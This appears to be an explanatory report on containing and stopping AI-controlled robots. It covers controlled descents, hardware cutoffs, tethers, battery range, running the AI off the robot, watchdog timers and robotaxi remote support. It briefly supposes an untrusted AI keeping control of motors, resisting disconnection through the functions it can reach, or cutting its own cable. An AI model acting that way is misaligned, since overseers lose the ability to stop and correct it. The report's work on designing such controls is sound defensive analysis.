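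Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the commercial reason for avoiding barriers, citing an Agility executive who says a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The article adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

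Kneeling is a better response than a sudden loss of power, but the evidence so far is a company's description and a video. Digit 5 will not ship until 2027, and NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for its person detection, describes final third-party certification as a later step. The success rate will have to be very high, because if each of 500 robots kneels ten times a day and one descent in 1,000 fails, the fleet will have five falls a day, each with a person nearby.

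Someone also has to be able to stop the robot when its detection fails. Agility has brought in FORT Robotics for this, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). FORT's equipment includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that extend the robot's awareness of people beyond what its own sensors detect.

FORT's chief technology officer, Nathan Bivans, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that an immediate power cut leaves a humanoid unable to catch itself or descend under control. He is right about the physics. He also wants robots to get permission over wireless links from a site-wide controller before entering each zone, and to slow down or reroute before resorting to a full stop. FORT has a commercial interest in this proposal. Its drawback for containment is that every link can fail, as Agility's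 did, and gives software another way to interfere with a stop.

### Who controls the descent?

A factory arm can stop safely without its AI, but a humanoid needs a working controller to lower itself to the ground safely. Stopping it safely therefore conflicts with stopping it independently of its AI. If the AI that the owner distrusts also controls the descent, it keeps control of the motors just when the owner wants to take control away. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second could travel 3 metres during a two-second descent.

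Some learned parts of a robot deserve less distrust than others. There is little reason to suspect that the small balance network in Figure's Helix 02 has aims, although it can make mistakes. The owner could let this network lower the robot to the ground if the planning model could not send it goals after the stop began.

A separate controller gives stronger protection. The stop would then work as follows.

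1. Switch: the stop signal disconnects the AI's commands from the motor drives and connects those of a separate computer.
2. Descent: this computer reads the tilt and joint sensors and runs a fixed routine for kneeling, with no AI model involved.
3. Cutoff: a hardware timer removes the power after a set time, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling.

The timer prevents either computer from keeping the robot moving indefinitely. If the descent has failed, the robot falls when the power is cut, but it still stops. Cutting the power also matters after a successful descent, because a kneeling robot with live motors can use its arms or stand up again.

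The routine can work only if the robot is still able to kneel, and a robot that is running or leaning far over may not be. A trusted monitor would therefore have to limit speed and posture during normal work and take over while the robot could still kneel, an approach known as runtime assurance. These limits make the robot slower and less agile, so owners will be tempted to relax them.

Agility does not say which computer keeps Digit balanced during its category 1 stop. The robot's onboard safety controller is separate from its main control system, but the stop is independent of the main system only if that system isn't doing the balancing.

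An immediate cutoff is still worth having as a backup. If a robot doesn't respond to the controlled stop and nobody is within its falling distance, letting it hit the floor with 620 joules of energy is better than leaving it running.

### The standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is the first international safety standard for industrial mobile robots that balance themselves. The original proposal, BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, explains that existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

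The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that require active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs, wheels or another means of moving on the ground. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a home. It also excludes road vehicles, aircraft and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

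By mid-2026 the text was a committee draft, which national experts can still comment on and change. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Digit 5 should reach customers before then.

Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the solution to the designer. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, describes the same aim. This is reasonable because robots differ so much, but the standard may therefore not require a descent controller separate from the AI. A manufacturer could perhaps comply by showing that its ordinary controller makes the robot kneel reliably enough. Robot makers have a large role in the drafting and an interest in keeping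 their design options open.

Measuring "reliably enough" is hard. Vicentini also co-wrote the IEEE report's chapter on stability, which says that engineers cannot prevent every hazard from a loss of balance in these robots, and can only reduce the risk and assess what remains. The chapter treats balancing as part of the safety system, but says that performance levels, which are based on hourly failure rates, suit it poorly. Whether a robot keeps its balance depends on its posture, the floor and how hard something pushes it, and it can fall even when no part has failed. Prather and Keller report that no standard tests exist for validating safety functions that rely on balance.

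Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a robot may have to step sideways or swing an arm to stay upright, and could hit someone. Velagapudi notes that a blow to the throat with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg bag could seriously injure a person. Designers might cut torque to the arms before the legs, but the robot could then no longer use its arms for balance and might drop its load.

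### Cars in fast traffic and aircraft in flight

Other machines need control for much longer after someone decides to stop them. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 5 seconds and 78 metres to stop. It is then stationary in a fast lane with traffic approaching from behind. Stalled robotaxis have caused trouble even on slower city streets. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car needs steering, brakes and a view of the surrounding traffic for perhaps tens of seconds.

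A drone with four rotors has no safe way to stop instantly. If it loses power at 50 metres, it hits the ground about 3 seconds later at roughly 31 metres a second, ignoring air resistance. A 2 kg drone would hit with about 980 joules of energy, more than the falling humanoid. A parachute can help if it has its own trigger and the drone is high enough for it to open. An aeroplane can glide without its engines but needs working control surfaces, and an airliner over an ocean may be hours from a runway.

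These differences affect how simple the backup controller can be. A fixed routine may be enough for a robot that needs two seconds to kneel. Steering across three lanes of traffic takes perception and judgement, so the backup begins to resemble the AI it replaces and becomes harder to verify for the same reasons. Owners then have to trust a second complex system, hand control to a person, or restrict where the machine may go.

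### An approved exit for each task

The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is doing. A humanoid carrying a box across an open floor could put the box down and kneel. On a staircase, it would first have to reach the landing. Stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, so Gill-Lakhowal wants teams to approve the exit states before anyone withdraws a robot's permission to act.

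Withdrawing permission differs from responding to a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorized. If an owner begins to distrust an AI and wants the machine to stop, ordinary safety devices won't trip, because nothing has broken and nobody is in danger. Factories may already have suitable ways to stop in their rules for machine states and batch processes, or in the positions that valves take when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check that these cover every case.

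The proposed test withdraws permission at random moments and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Teams should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuators, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout. Random testing is good at finding common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If 300 withdrawals produce no bad exits, teams can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% would go wrong in similar conditions.

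An exit plan also lets the robot keep moving for a while. To keep the AI contained, it should not be able to choose the exit, extend it or decide when it is complete. On the staircase, the robot would therefore need a separate controller that can walk it to the landing, which is considerably harder to build than one that can make it kneel.

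## What can a cable or rail restrain?

A cable or rail can restrain a robot's body if it can withstand the robot's strongest pull and the robot can't undo it. It works without a controller, which is useful for a humanoid. If a line from the ceiling will catch the robot, someone can cut the power without waiting for it to kneel, so a safe stop no longer depends on software. However, the robot can only go where the line reaches.

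A tether may hold a machine back, supply its power, carry its data, or do any combination of these. Many tethers restrain very little. Only a cable that is anchored and strong enough to take the load limits movement directly. A power cable limits movement only if the machine has no battery. The effect of cutting a data cable or wireless link depends on how much of the AI runs on board.

### The force needed to stop a robot

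An 80 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has a kinetic energy of ½mv², or 360 joules, and a cable that stops it has to absorb all of this. If the cable stops the robot over a distance d, the average force is

F = mv²/2d

If the robot stops over a distance of 0.2 metres, the average force is 1,800 newtons (1.8 kN), a little over twice the robot's weight. The peak force is higher, and in a cable that stretches like a spring it is twice the average, or 3.6 kN. The robot may also still be pushing, which could add around 0.6 kN if its feet have a good grip.

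These loads are modest for steel, since a wire rope 6 millimetres thick typically breaks at around 20 kN. The fastenings and the robot's frame are more likely to fail than the cable, especially if the cable barely stretches. A cable that stopped the same robot within 2 centimetres would have to apply an average force of 18 kN.

The force grows with the square of the speed, and some humanoids are now fast. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that the winner covered 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of about 7 metres a second. Stopping an 80 kg robot at that speed within 0.2 metres would take an average force of nearly 10,000 newtons. The easiest remedy is a short line, which leaves the robot little room to build up speed. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, half a metre of slack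 lets it reach only 1.7 metres a second, and the average force needed to stop it in the same distance drops to 600 newtons.

People still have to stay outside the robot's reach, which extends beyond the end of the line. Suppose a 2-metre line runs from a floor anchor to the robot's waist and stretches by 0.2 metres. If the robot's outstretched fingertips are about 1.1 metres from its waist, it can touch someone about 3.3 metres from the anchor. It can throw or drop things further than that.

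### Unplugging a robot that has a battery

Unplugging a modern humanoid has almost no immediate effect. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for 5 hours at peak performance, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. At an assumed walking pace of 1 metre a second, a fully charged robot could cover 18 kilometres after being unplugged. If harder work doubled the draw, it could still operate for two and a half hours and walk 9 kilometres.

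Other manufacturers' figures are similar. Unitree lists a 0.972 kilowatt-hour battery and a runtime of about 3 hours for its 70 kg H2 Plus, enough for roughly 11 kilometres at the same pace. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech considers two to four hours typical of full-size humanoids, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). UBTech's newest model should run for up to eight hours.

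Independent measurements are scarcer. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) measured a draw of 111 watts from a small Unitree G1 that was only standing. At that rate its battery would last about 3.8 hours, although the estimate comes from a single 60-second trial. The Beijing race provides little evidence of range on one charge, because the judges' duties included recording battery swaps (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026).

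Four-legged robots provide better evidence on distance. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found that a Unitree Go2 robot dog often stopped because a motor overheated, well before its battery was empty. Carrying 5 kg and using an ordinary learned controller, it shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. With a controller they trained to spread heat across the joints, the same robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres. The software change removed an accidental limit on the robot's range. Krywko (2026), in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, reports that a different robot dog has run a full marathon on one charge.

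A robot can hurt someone in a second, so a battery life of several hours doesn't protect people nearby. It could still help if an owner lost control of a robot, because the robot would stop within the day unless it recharged. But manufacturers are working to remove this limit too. Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in 3 minutes, and each charged spare gives it another four hours. UBTech's Walker S3 stays on while its batteries are changed, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Agility has designed Digit 5 to work for 90 minutes after 9 minutes of charging, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) reports. An owner who wants to rely on battery life therefore needs a way to cut off the chargers and lock up the spare batteries.

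A power cable can contain a humanoid only if the robot has no main battery, just a small reserve for kneeling, which takes about half a watt-hour. A bank of capacitors could hold one watt-hour. A humanoid drawing 460 watts would use that in about 8 seconds, which is long enough to kneel but not to walk more than about 8 metres.

### Bolts, overhead lines and umbilicals

The table compares five common arrangements.

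| Arrangement | Holds the machine back | Supplies its power | Carries its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | Yes, through the bolts | Yes, usually with no main battery | Usually |
| Humanoid on an overhead line | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Power-tethered drone | Yes, if the cable is strong enough | Yes, often with a backup battery | Often |
| Underwater vehicle on an umbilical | Yes, at the end of the cable | Usually | Yes |
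| Fibre-optic drone | Hardly | No | Yes |

The factory arm is the most thoroughly contained of these. Separate parts hold it in place, supply its power and carry its data, so it stays fixed if someone unplugs it or its data cable breaks.

Humanoid laboratories commonly use overhead tethers, mainly to protect the robots. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that developers do almost all their testing with a crane, hoist or tether, because the robots are heavy and falls often damage them. More recently, *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid that can switch between feet and wheels, and lists an overhead crane as the safety protection in its hardware tests.

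The line has to be long enough for the robot to walk but short enough to catch a fall. If it hangs from a point 2.6 metres above the robot's shoulders and is 2.8 metres long, the robot can move about 1 metre in any direction and can drop 20 centimetres before the line goes tight. To move 2 metres, the robot needs a line of about 3.3 metres, which lets it drop almost 70 centimetres, and it may hit the floor before the line goes tight.

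Laboratories avoid this by hanging the line from a trolley or crane that follows the robot, but the robot may then have to pull it along. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs with a humanoid. Ten ended in falls, and four ended with the robot in a position from which it couldn't continue walking. Drag from the safety hoist was one of several factors that could make the walking controller pause indefinitely.

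A power-tethered drone takes electricity from a ground station and can hover for many hours. The cable usually runs at high voltage, which requires less current and so allows a thinner, lighter wire. A small drone is easy to restrain. A 5 kg drone with a maximum thrust of twice its weight pulls with less than 100 newtons in steady flight, though a sudden jerk can be much stronger. A drone with a backup battery for landing after a power failure can also use it to fly away if the cable comes loose.

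Underwater vehicles have umbilicals because radio hardly penetrates seawater and heavy work soon drains a battery. Many of these cables have an armoured layer strong enough to lift the vehicle, so the crew can haul it back even if its thrusters and computers have failed. This unusually complete control is possible because open water has little for the cable to catch on, and an unpowered vehicle can safely float or hang from the cable. The umbilical can snag close to a wreck or an oil platform.

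### From tethered to untethered at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 to develop robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. At the trials in December 2013, cables supplied the robots with power and lines caught them when they fell. By the finals in June 2015, the robots had no cables for power or data and no lines to keep them upright (Crowe, 2015, *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course*).

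The scores improved anyway. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 13 of 16 teams scored at the trials and 3 won more than half the points. At the finals, 19 of 23 teams scored and 10 won more than half, although they had one hour for all eight tasks and a poor radio link for much of it. The comparison is rough because the format had changed. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), which describes one of the competing robots, reports that DARPA reduced the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the finals. People also still controlled much of what the robots did. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) says that the runner-up's robot worked under "scrupulous direct teleoperation".

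The loss of the lines was most obvious when robots fell. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) reports that on the first day "robot after robot teetered and fell". IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* describes people rushing in with a gantry to lift them, but one robot, CHIMP, got up by itself. Carnegie Mellon University had built this 200 kg machine with tracks on all four limbs and designed it to be stable without active balance. A month later, Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the whole contest a failure. That judgment now looks too harsh, since the runner-up's team has a humanoid that opens doors and sorts objects largely by itself.

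DARPA removed the lines before most of the robots could stay upright, because a robot that has to climb through rubble can't trail a cable to a fixed anchor. The contest also showed a weakness of cables as containment. The robots had to pick up a power tool and cut a hole through a wall, and a robot that can do that might also cut its cable. As with the bolts of a factory arm, the fastenings need to be out of the robot's reach, and the line should withstand any tool the robot works with.

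### Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

Many of the drones in the war in Ukraine trail a cable that barely restrains them. The pilot steers through a thin glass fibre, which makes the drone immune to radio jamming. dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains that the drone carries the fibre on a spool, which limits its range and payload. The fibre unwinds as the drone flies, so the drone doesn't have to drag it. A bare fibre also breaks under a pull of a few tens of newtons, whereas stopping the 80 kg robot took 1,800 newtons.

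The length of the fibre also does little to confine a drone. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres are on sale in Russia. A circle with that radius covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. The drone's battery and the weight of the spool will usually stop the drone before the fibre runs out.

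Both sides have adopted the fibre because it preserves the pilot's control. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026) describes growing Russian use. Jamming doesn't stop these drones, so defenders have to attack the fibre. *'Smart Barbed Wire'* (Chapple) describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that snags and cuts it.

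A data cable would let the owner of an untrusted AI send it an order to stop even if someone jams the radio, just as it lets a pilot keep commanding a drone. But the order works only if the machine obeys it. A drone with a capable AI on board could also fly on after the fibre breaks, whereas one without its own AI loses its pilot.

### Work that a restraining tether allows

A restraining tether suits work that stays in one place, such as loading a machine, sorting parts or packing boxes at a bench. It also suits trials of a new model, because the robot doesn't need to go anywhere else. An overhead rail extends the workspace into a strip, so a humanoid under a 30-metre rail could serve a production line of that length. But two robots on the same rail can't pass each other, and cables on the floor tangle when robots cross paths. Tethered drones can watch over a fixed site, and tethered underwater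 vehicles can inspect a hull or a pipeline.

Within its circle, the robot can still do any harm its arms allow, such as dropping a phone into water.

A tether rules out most work that involves moving from place to place. A robot can't take one through a door that has to close behind it, into a lift or around a busy warehouse, and cars and delivery drones can't use one at all. In a home, the cable would catch on furniture and trip people. Companies are developing humanoids for this kind of mobile work. If a robot will stay at one bench, an arm bolted in place can often do the job, and it can't fall over.

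## What control comes from running the AI off the robot?

When the AI runs on a computer outside the robot, the owner can disconnect it by cutting the link between them. This works even for mobile robots that can't trail a cable. A robot that only carries out commands from outside will then run out of commands, often within about a second, but a robot with its own motion model may be able to finish its task.

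### From remote-brained robots to cloud robotics

Masayuki Inaba, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, built robots of this kind in the 1990s. *Remote-Brained Robots* (Inaba, 1997) describes a design that keeps brain and body separate "both conceptually and physically" and connects them by wireless. The purpose was to reduce the robot's weight rather than to contain it. *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach* (Inaba, Kagami and colleagues, 2000) explains that robots with common sense would probably need massively parallel computers, and that it is hard to build an agile robot that carries them.

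One early robot controlled this way was ape-like, with two arms and two legs. It weighed about 2.5 kg with its batteries, according to Sheta, Ghatasheh and colleagues (2019) in *Robotics Evolution*. It sent sensor data by radio to a Unix workstation, which computed its movements and balance and sent motion signals back on a second radio channel. Almost all of the AI ran off the robot, so switching off one transmitter would have removed nearly all control over its limbs. However, *Development of a remote-brained humanoid for research on whole body action* notes that the simple wireless interface of the earlier robots limited their actions.

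In 2010 James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" for robots that use servers over the internet. Sheta and colleagues report that he expected these robots to be lighter, cheaper and smarter because remote servers would do the heavy computing. Cloud robotics also changed who could stop the AI. Inaba's workstation belonged to the laboratory that used the robot, whereas a cloud server usually belongs to another company and may serve thousands of robots.

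### Why fast control stays on the body

A planner that decides what to pick up next makes a decision every few seconds, so a one-second delay matters little, but it matters more for actions that need precise timing. Hansen and Xu tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planning model, finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is good enough for moving on to the next task, but a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second covers 48 centimetres in that time.

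A VLA has to issue commands much faster, at tens of times a second (hertz, or Hz). *DaDu-Corki* (2024) gives 30 Hz as the minimum for a robot arm and 100 Hz as preferable. The system it measured ran a fairly small model on a high-end graphics processor and took up to 249 milliseconds per camera frame, or about four commands a second. Even with an infinitely fast model, the system would have reached only 22 Hz, because it had to finish computation, communication and control for each command before starting the next.

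Newer systems avoid this wait by producing many commands at once, a method called action chunking. *Kairos* (2026) describes how each call to the model returns a chunk of N actions, and the next call starts while the robot is still carrying out the current chunk. The robot can then move smoothly even though the model replies only a few times a second.

Chunking doesn't help with balance, because nobody can compute the response to a push before the push happens. In the pendulum model of a humanoid, a small lean grows by a factor of 2.3 during a delay of 250 milliseconds and by a factor of 27 during a delay of one second. Balance loops therefore run on the robot, at hundreds of hertz or more. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a controller that needs a response within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres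 from the server, even if the server computes instantly.

Unpredictable delay is also a bigger problem than average delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the delay and availability of a cloud connection are hard to bound. It concludes that task reasoning can often run remotely, even when the robot must validate actions, control its motion and handle timeouts locally. The first three columns below follow the survey's comparison of four arrangements, and the last gives the usual effect of cutting the link.

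| Where the AI runs | Main strength | Main limit | What cutting the link removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Short delays, no network needed | Memory, power and cooling | Little or nothing |
| Server on the site | Larger model, shared by several robots | Network delays and queues | The VLA's commands |
| Cloud | Large shared computers, services for a whole fleet | Longer delays and outages | Planning, and any motion commands from the cloud |
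| Split | Slow reasoning outside, fast motion on board | Keeping the two parts consistent | New goals, but not the ability to move |

An on-site server is the most attractive of these options for containment because the owner can keep it in a locked room and unplug it by hand without asking a supplier.

### Google's models, from cloud to robot

Google's robotics models began with a cloud design and now offer a choice of computing on or off the robot. The original design, from March 2025, ran a vision-language-action (VLA) model in the cloud and a decoder on the robot, and took about 250 milliseconds to go from observation to action. *Gemini Robotics* explains that the robot still received commands at 50 Hz because each reply produced a chunk of several actions. At that rate, 250 milliseconds is enough time for 12.5 actions, so a chunk needs at least 13 to keep the robot moving until the next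 one arrives. A robot that loses its link just after receiving a chunk therefore has at least 13 actions left to carry out.

Three months later Google had a version that needed no link. *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) reports that it ran entirely on local hardware and performed similarly to the cloud model. That probably overstates its performance a little, since Parada, in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, still recommended the cloud model to developers who wanted the best results on unfamiliar or complex tasks.

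The family that Google released in July 2026 has three members.

- Gemini Robotics ER 2 does the reasoning. It talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes and hands the movements to a VLA. Developers reach it over the internet.
- Gemini Robotics 2 is the main VLA. It can control a whole humanoid, including walking and crouching.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs locally.

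Parada does not specify where Gemini Robotics 2 runs, but the existence of a separate local version suggests that the main one needs more computing power than many robots carry. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. In *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction*, Dotson (2026) reports that the new model packed car parts with a 96% success rate in trials at Mercedes-Benz, but that its rate on other tasks was as low as 30%.

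The local model is less versatile. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints, and puts walking robots outside the model's scope. But the model is improving quickly. On one two-armed robot new to both versions, the 2026 model succeeded 76% of the time after training, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Google DeepMind recommends leaving balance and force control to separate low-level controllers and adding hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

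A developer can combine ER 2 with the on-device VLA. Cutting the link to that robot removes ER 2, its planner, but the robot can still move its arms because the VLA runs on board.

### What happens after the link is cut

Suppose a VLA in the cloud controls a robot arm, and the owner disconnects it. The robot stops in the following steps.

1. Silence: the robot receives no new commands. For the first fraction of a second, this looks the same as an ordinary network delay.
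2. Buffered actions: the arm continues with the commands it already has. If it has 50 actions and carries them out at 50 Hz, they last one second, in which a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels half a metre.
3. Watchdog: every message that arrives resets a watchdog timer on the robot. When no message arrives within the set time, the timer runs out and triggers a stop.
4. Stop: the motors brake, and the power goes off if the design calls for it. A humanoid would need to kneel first.

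The watchdog can time out before the robot finishes its current chunk of actions. If the watchdog then discards the remaining actions, a timeout of 0.2 seconds limits the hand to 10 centimetres of travel before it starts to brake. If the robot is allowed to finish the chunk, the hand still travels the full half metre.

If commands stop arriving and the robot has no watchdog, what it does next depends on the type of command it was receiving. An arm that receives target positions will normally reach the last one and stay there with its motors on. A wheeled base that receives target speeds may keep rolling at the last speed until it hits something.

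A very short timeout isn't practical, because network delays vary. A robot that receives 50 messages a second gets 4.3 million a day. If one in a million is late enough to trip the watchdog, the robot stops unnecessarily about four times a day, and someone will want to lengthen the timeout.

The timeout must also be longer than the normal gap between messages. The work cell that Ding and colleagues built has a timeout of 192 milliseconds, so a cloud model that sends a chunk every 250 milliseconds would trip it every time. Engineers can solve this with a separate permission signal, a tiny message that a safety controller sends many times a second. The owner can then stop the robot by ending that signal, even if the AI's server keeps sending messages.

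The timer has to be on the robot, since a remote one can't send a stop command over a dead link. Ideally it runs on a separate safety controller that can cut motor power, not on the computer that runs the onboard AI.

### Hiding delays makes a robot harder to stop

Some of the methods engineers use to hide network delays weaken the control that the network provides. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) proposes a design in which the cloud uses a learned model to predict how the scene will change and sends the next K steps in advance, without waiting to see the result of each movement. The robot moves more smoothly, but the owner can no longer withhold those steps at the server. In two seconds of buffered motion, the hand in the earlier example would travel a metre.

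In the same design, a computer near the robot checks each step before the motors carry it out, and blocks the sequence if it finds a safety violation. This check keeps working after the link fails.

A robot with an onboard VLA may need no buffer of movements, because it can generate them from its last instruction. Carrying bowls to a counter might take 30 seconds, long enough for a robot walking at 1 metre a second to cover 30 metres. A watchdog that monitors only the joint commands would not trigger, since the VLA would still be producing them. One remedy is to give each instruction an expiry time. If an instruction expires after 5 seconds unless the owner's system renews it, the robot can walk at most 5 metres before it must begin a safe stop.

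### Logs, checks and fleet-wide revocation

Off-board computing gives owners a central record. A server can store the images it receives and the commands it sends on disks that the robot can't physically reach and that survive if the robot crashes or catches fire. The AI should not have permission to edit this record. If part of the model runs on the robot, the record is incomplete because it shows what the server sent but not necessarily how the joints moved, so investigators would also need the robot's own data.

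Running the AI off the robot also lets a separate program check commands on their way to the robot. A planner's commands are easier to check than a VLA's. ER 2, a planner, produces text and calls named functions, so a filter can reject a forbidden function or ask a person to approve it. A VLA produces numbers, and a filter can enforce a speed limit on them but can't easily tell whether the robot's hand is holding a phone over a bowl of water. If the model is split between the robot and a remote computer, the data sent between them may mean nothing outside the model, so the check has to come after the onboard part has turned the data into movements. *Physical AI* notes that speed limits and safety filters can alter an action after the model has produced it, and a filter at that point works for both local and remote models.

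The biggest gain is that an operator who finds a dangerous fault can block the model's access to every robot with one change on the server. If each of 1,000 robots had its own copy of the model and a technician needed ten minutes to disable each copy, disabling them all would take 167 working hours. A remote update would be quicker, but only for robots that are online and accept it.

The company that runs the server has this power, and it may not own the robots. Google can refuse any customer's requests to ER 2, while a customer can only stop its own robots from using the model. If central control fails, a whole fleet can stop at once. With local models, the supplier instead controls who gets a copy. Google restricts On-Device 2 to selected testers, but closing an account would not by itself disable a model that runs without a network.

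### What the link does not control

Cutting the link leaves the robot powered and its motion controller running, so an arm that is pressing someone against a wall may hold its last position and keep pressing. Loss of the link should therefore trigger a motor stop, with a hardwired cutoff as a backup. The contactor in that cutoff physically interrupts the current, whereas a lost network connection affects the motors only when something on the robot responds to it.

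Disconnecting a robot also leaves the AI running. ER 2 can call other functions and coordinate several robots, and an AI with reasons to resist could use the ones it can still reach. Someone has to stop the process on the servers as well, which a customer of a cloud service usually can't do directly.

A remote AI is easy to separate from its robot, but it runs in a data centre with fast computers and network connections. An AI that runs entirely on a robot with no radio is harder to separate from the motors, but it stops when the battery is removed and has no network to act through. If the robot could injure people nearby, being able to disconnect the AI quickly matters more. If the main worry is what a very capable planner might do through computers, the isolated robot may be the better choice.

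### The commercial pull towards onboard models

Customers want robots that keep working when the network fails. Parada gives this reason for On-Device 2, along with avoiding network delays. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and robots in basements, farms or disaster areas will often have a worse one. Many people would also rather not send video of their home to a data centre. *Mastering Edge AI on Raspberry Pi with LiteRT and Gemma* (Wang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) promotes offline robots with "zero cloud dependencies" that run on a computer about the size of a credit card. A board that small can't run the largest models, but its low price lets hobbyists build offline robots.

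Limited battery power, however, favors running the AI off the robot. In 2025 tests, *Gemini Robotics* compared Google's model with two others that ran on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that can draw 450 watts. The Figure 03 humanoid draws about 460 watts on average, so running such a card at full load from its battery would cut its runtime from 5 hours to about 2.5. More efficient chips are reducing this loss of runtime. Suppliers also have reasons to keep their best models in the cloud, where they can charge for each use, update every customer at once and avoid handing out copies.

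For the next few years, planning will probably run in the cloud and motion control on the robot. This arrangement helps containment because the owner can still disconnect the planner, which is the part more likely to have aims of its own. But it will last only until the robot's onboard hardware can run a good planner.

Owners who want to keep this control can demand a robot whose safety controller cuts motor power, after a safe descent if necessary, unless it keeps receiving permission from outside the robot. This works wherever the AI runs, as long as the AI can't produce the permission signal itself. However, the robot stops whenever the connection drops, which is the problem that onboard models solve.

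## What happens when remote support fails?

When remote support fails, a machine that depends on it usually stops. The danger depends on where it stops and how many others stop with it. The best evidence comes from robotaxis. Their AI runs on board, so they can drive without a connection, but they still rely on remote staff when the software can't confidently determine what to do. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many robotaxis in each city stopped in traffic on a single day.

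### Driving from a distance and giving advice

In teleoperation, a distant person controls the machine's motion directly, for example with a joystick. In remote assistance, the person only gives advice or confirms a plan, and the machine still controls its own motion.

| | Teleoperation | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the motion | The distant person | The AI on the machine |
| Delay it tolerates | About 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before driving gets measurably worse | Several seconds, if the machine can wait safely |
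| Machines per person | One at a time | Dozens, if few need help at once |
| Effect of losing the link | The machine has no driver | The machine can drive on until it needs an answer |

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Six replied that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a tool that could prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 3 kilometres an hour, but had never used it outside training.

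Tesla was the exception in allowing its staff to drive a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is almost stationary, and they can't exceed 16 kilometres an hour. Tesla's letter adds that the car's automated driving system has to grant this access.

That condition matters for containment because the AI's own software shouldn't be able to stop an owner who distrusts it from taking control of the car. Remote assistance gives people even less control, since the AI can reject whatever they suggest. The companies present this veto as protection against bad advice, which is sensible, but an AI with poor judgement could also reject good advice.

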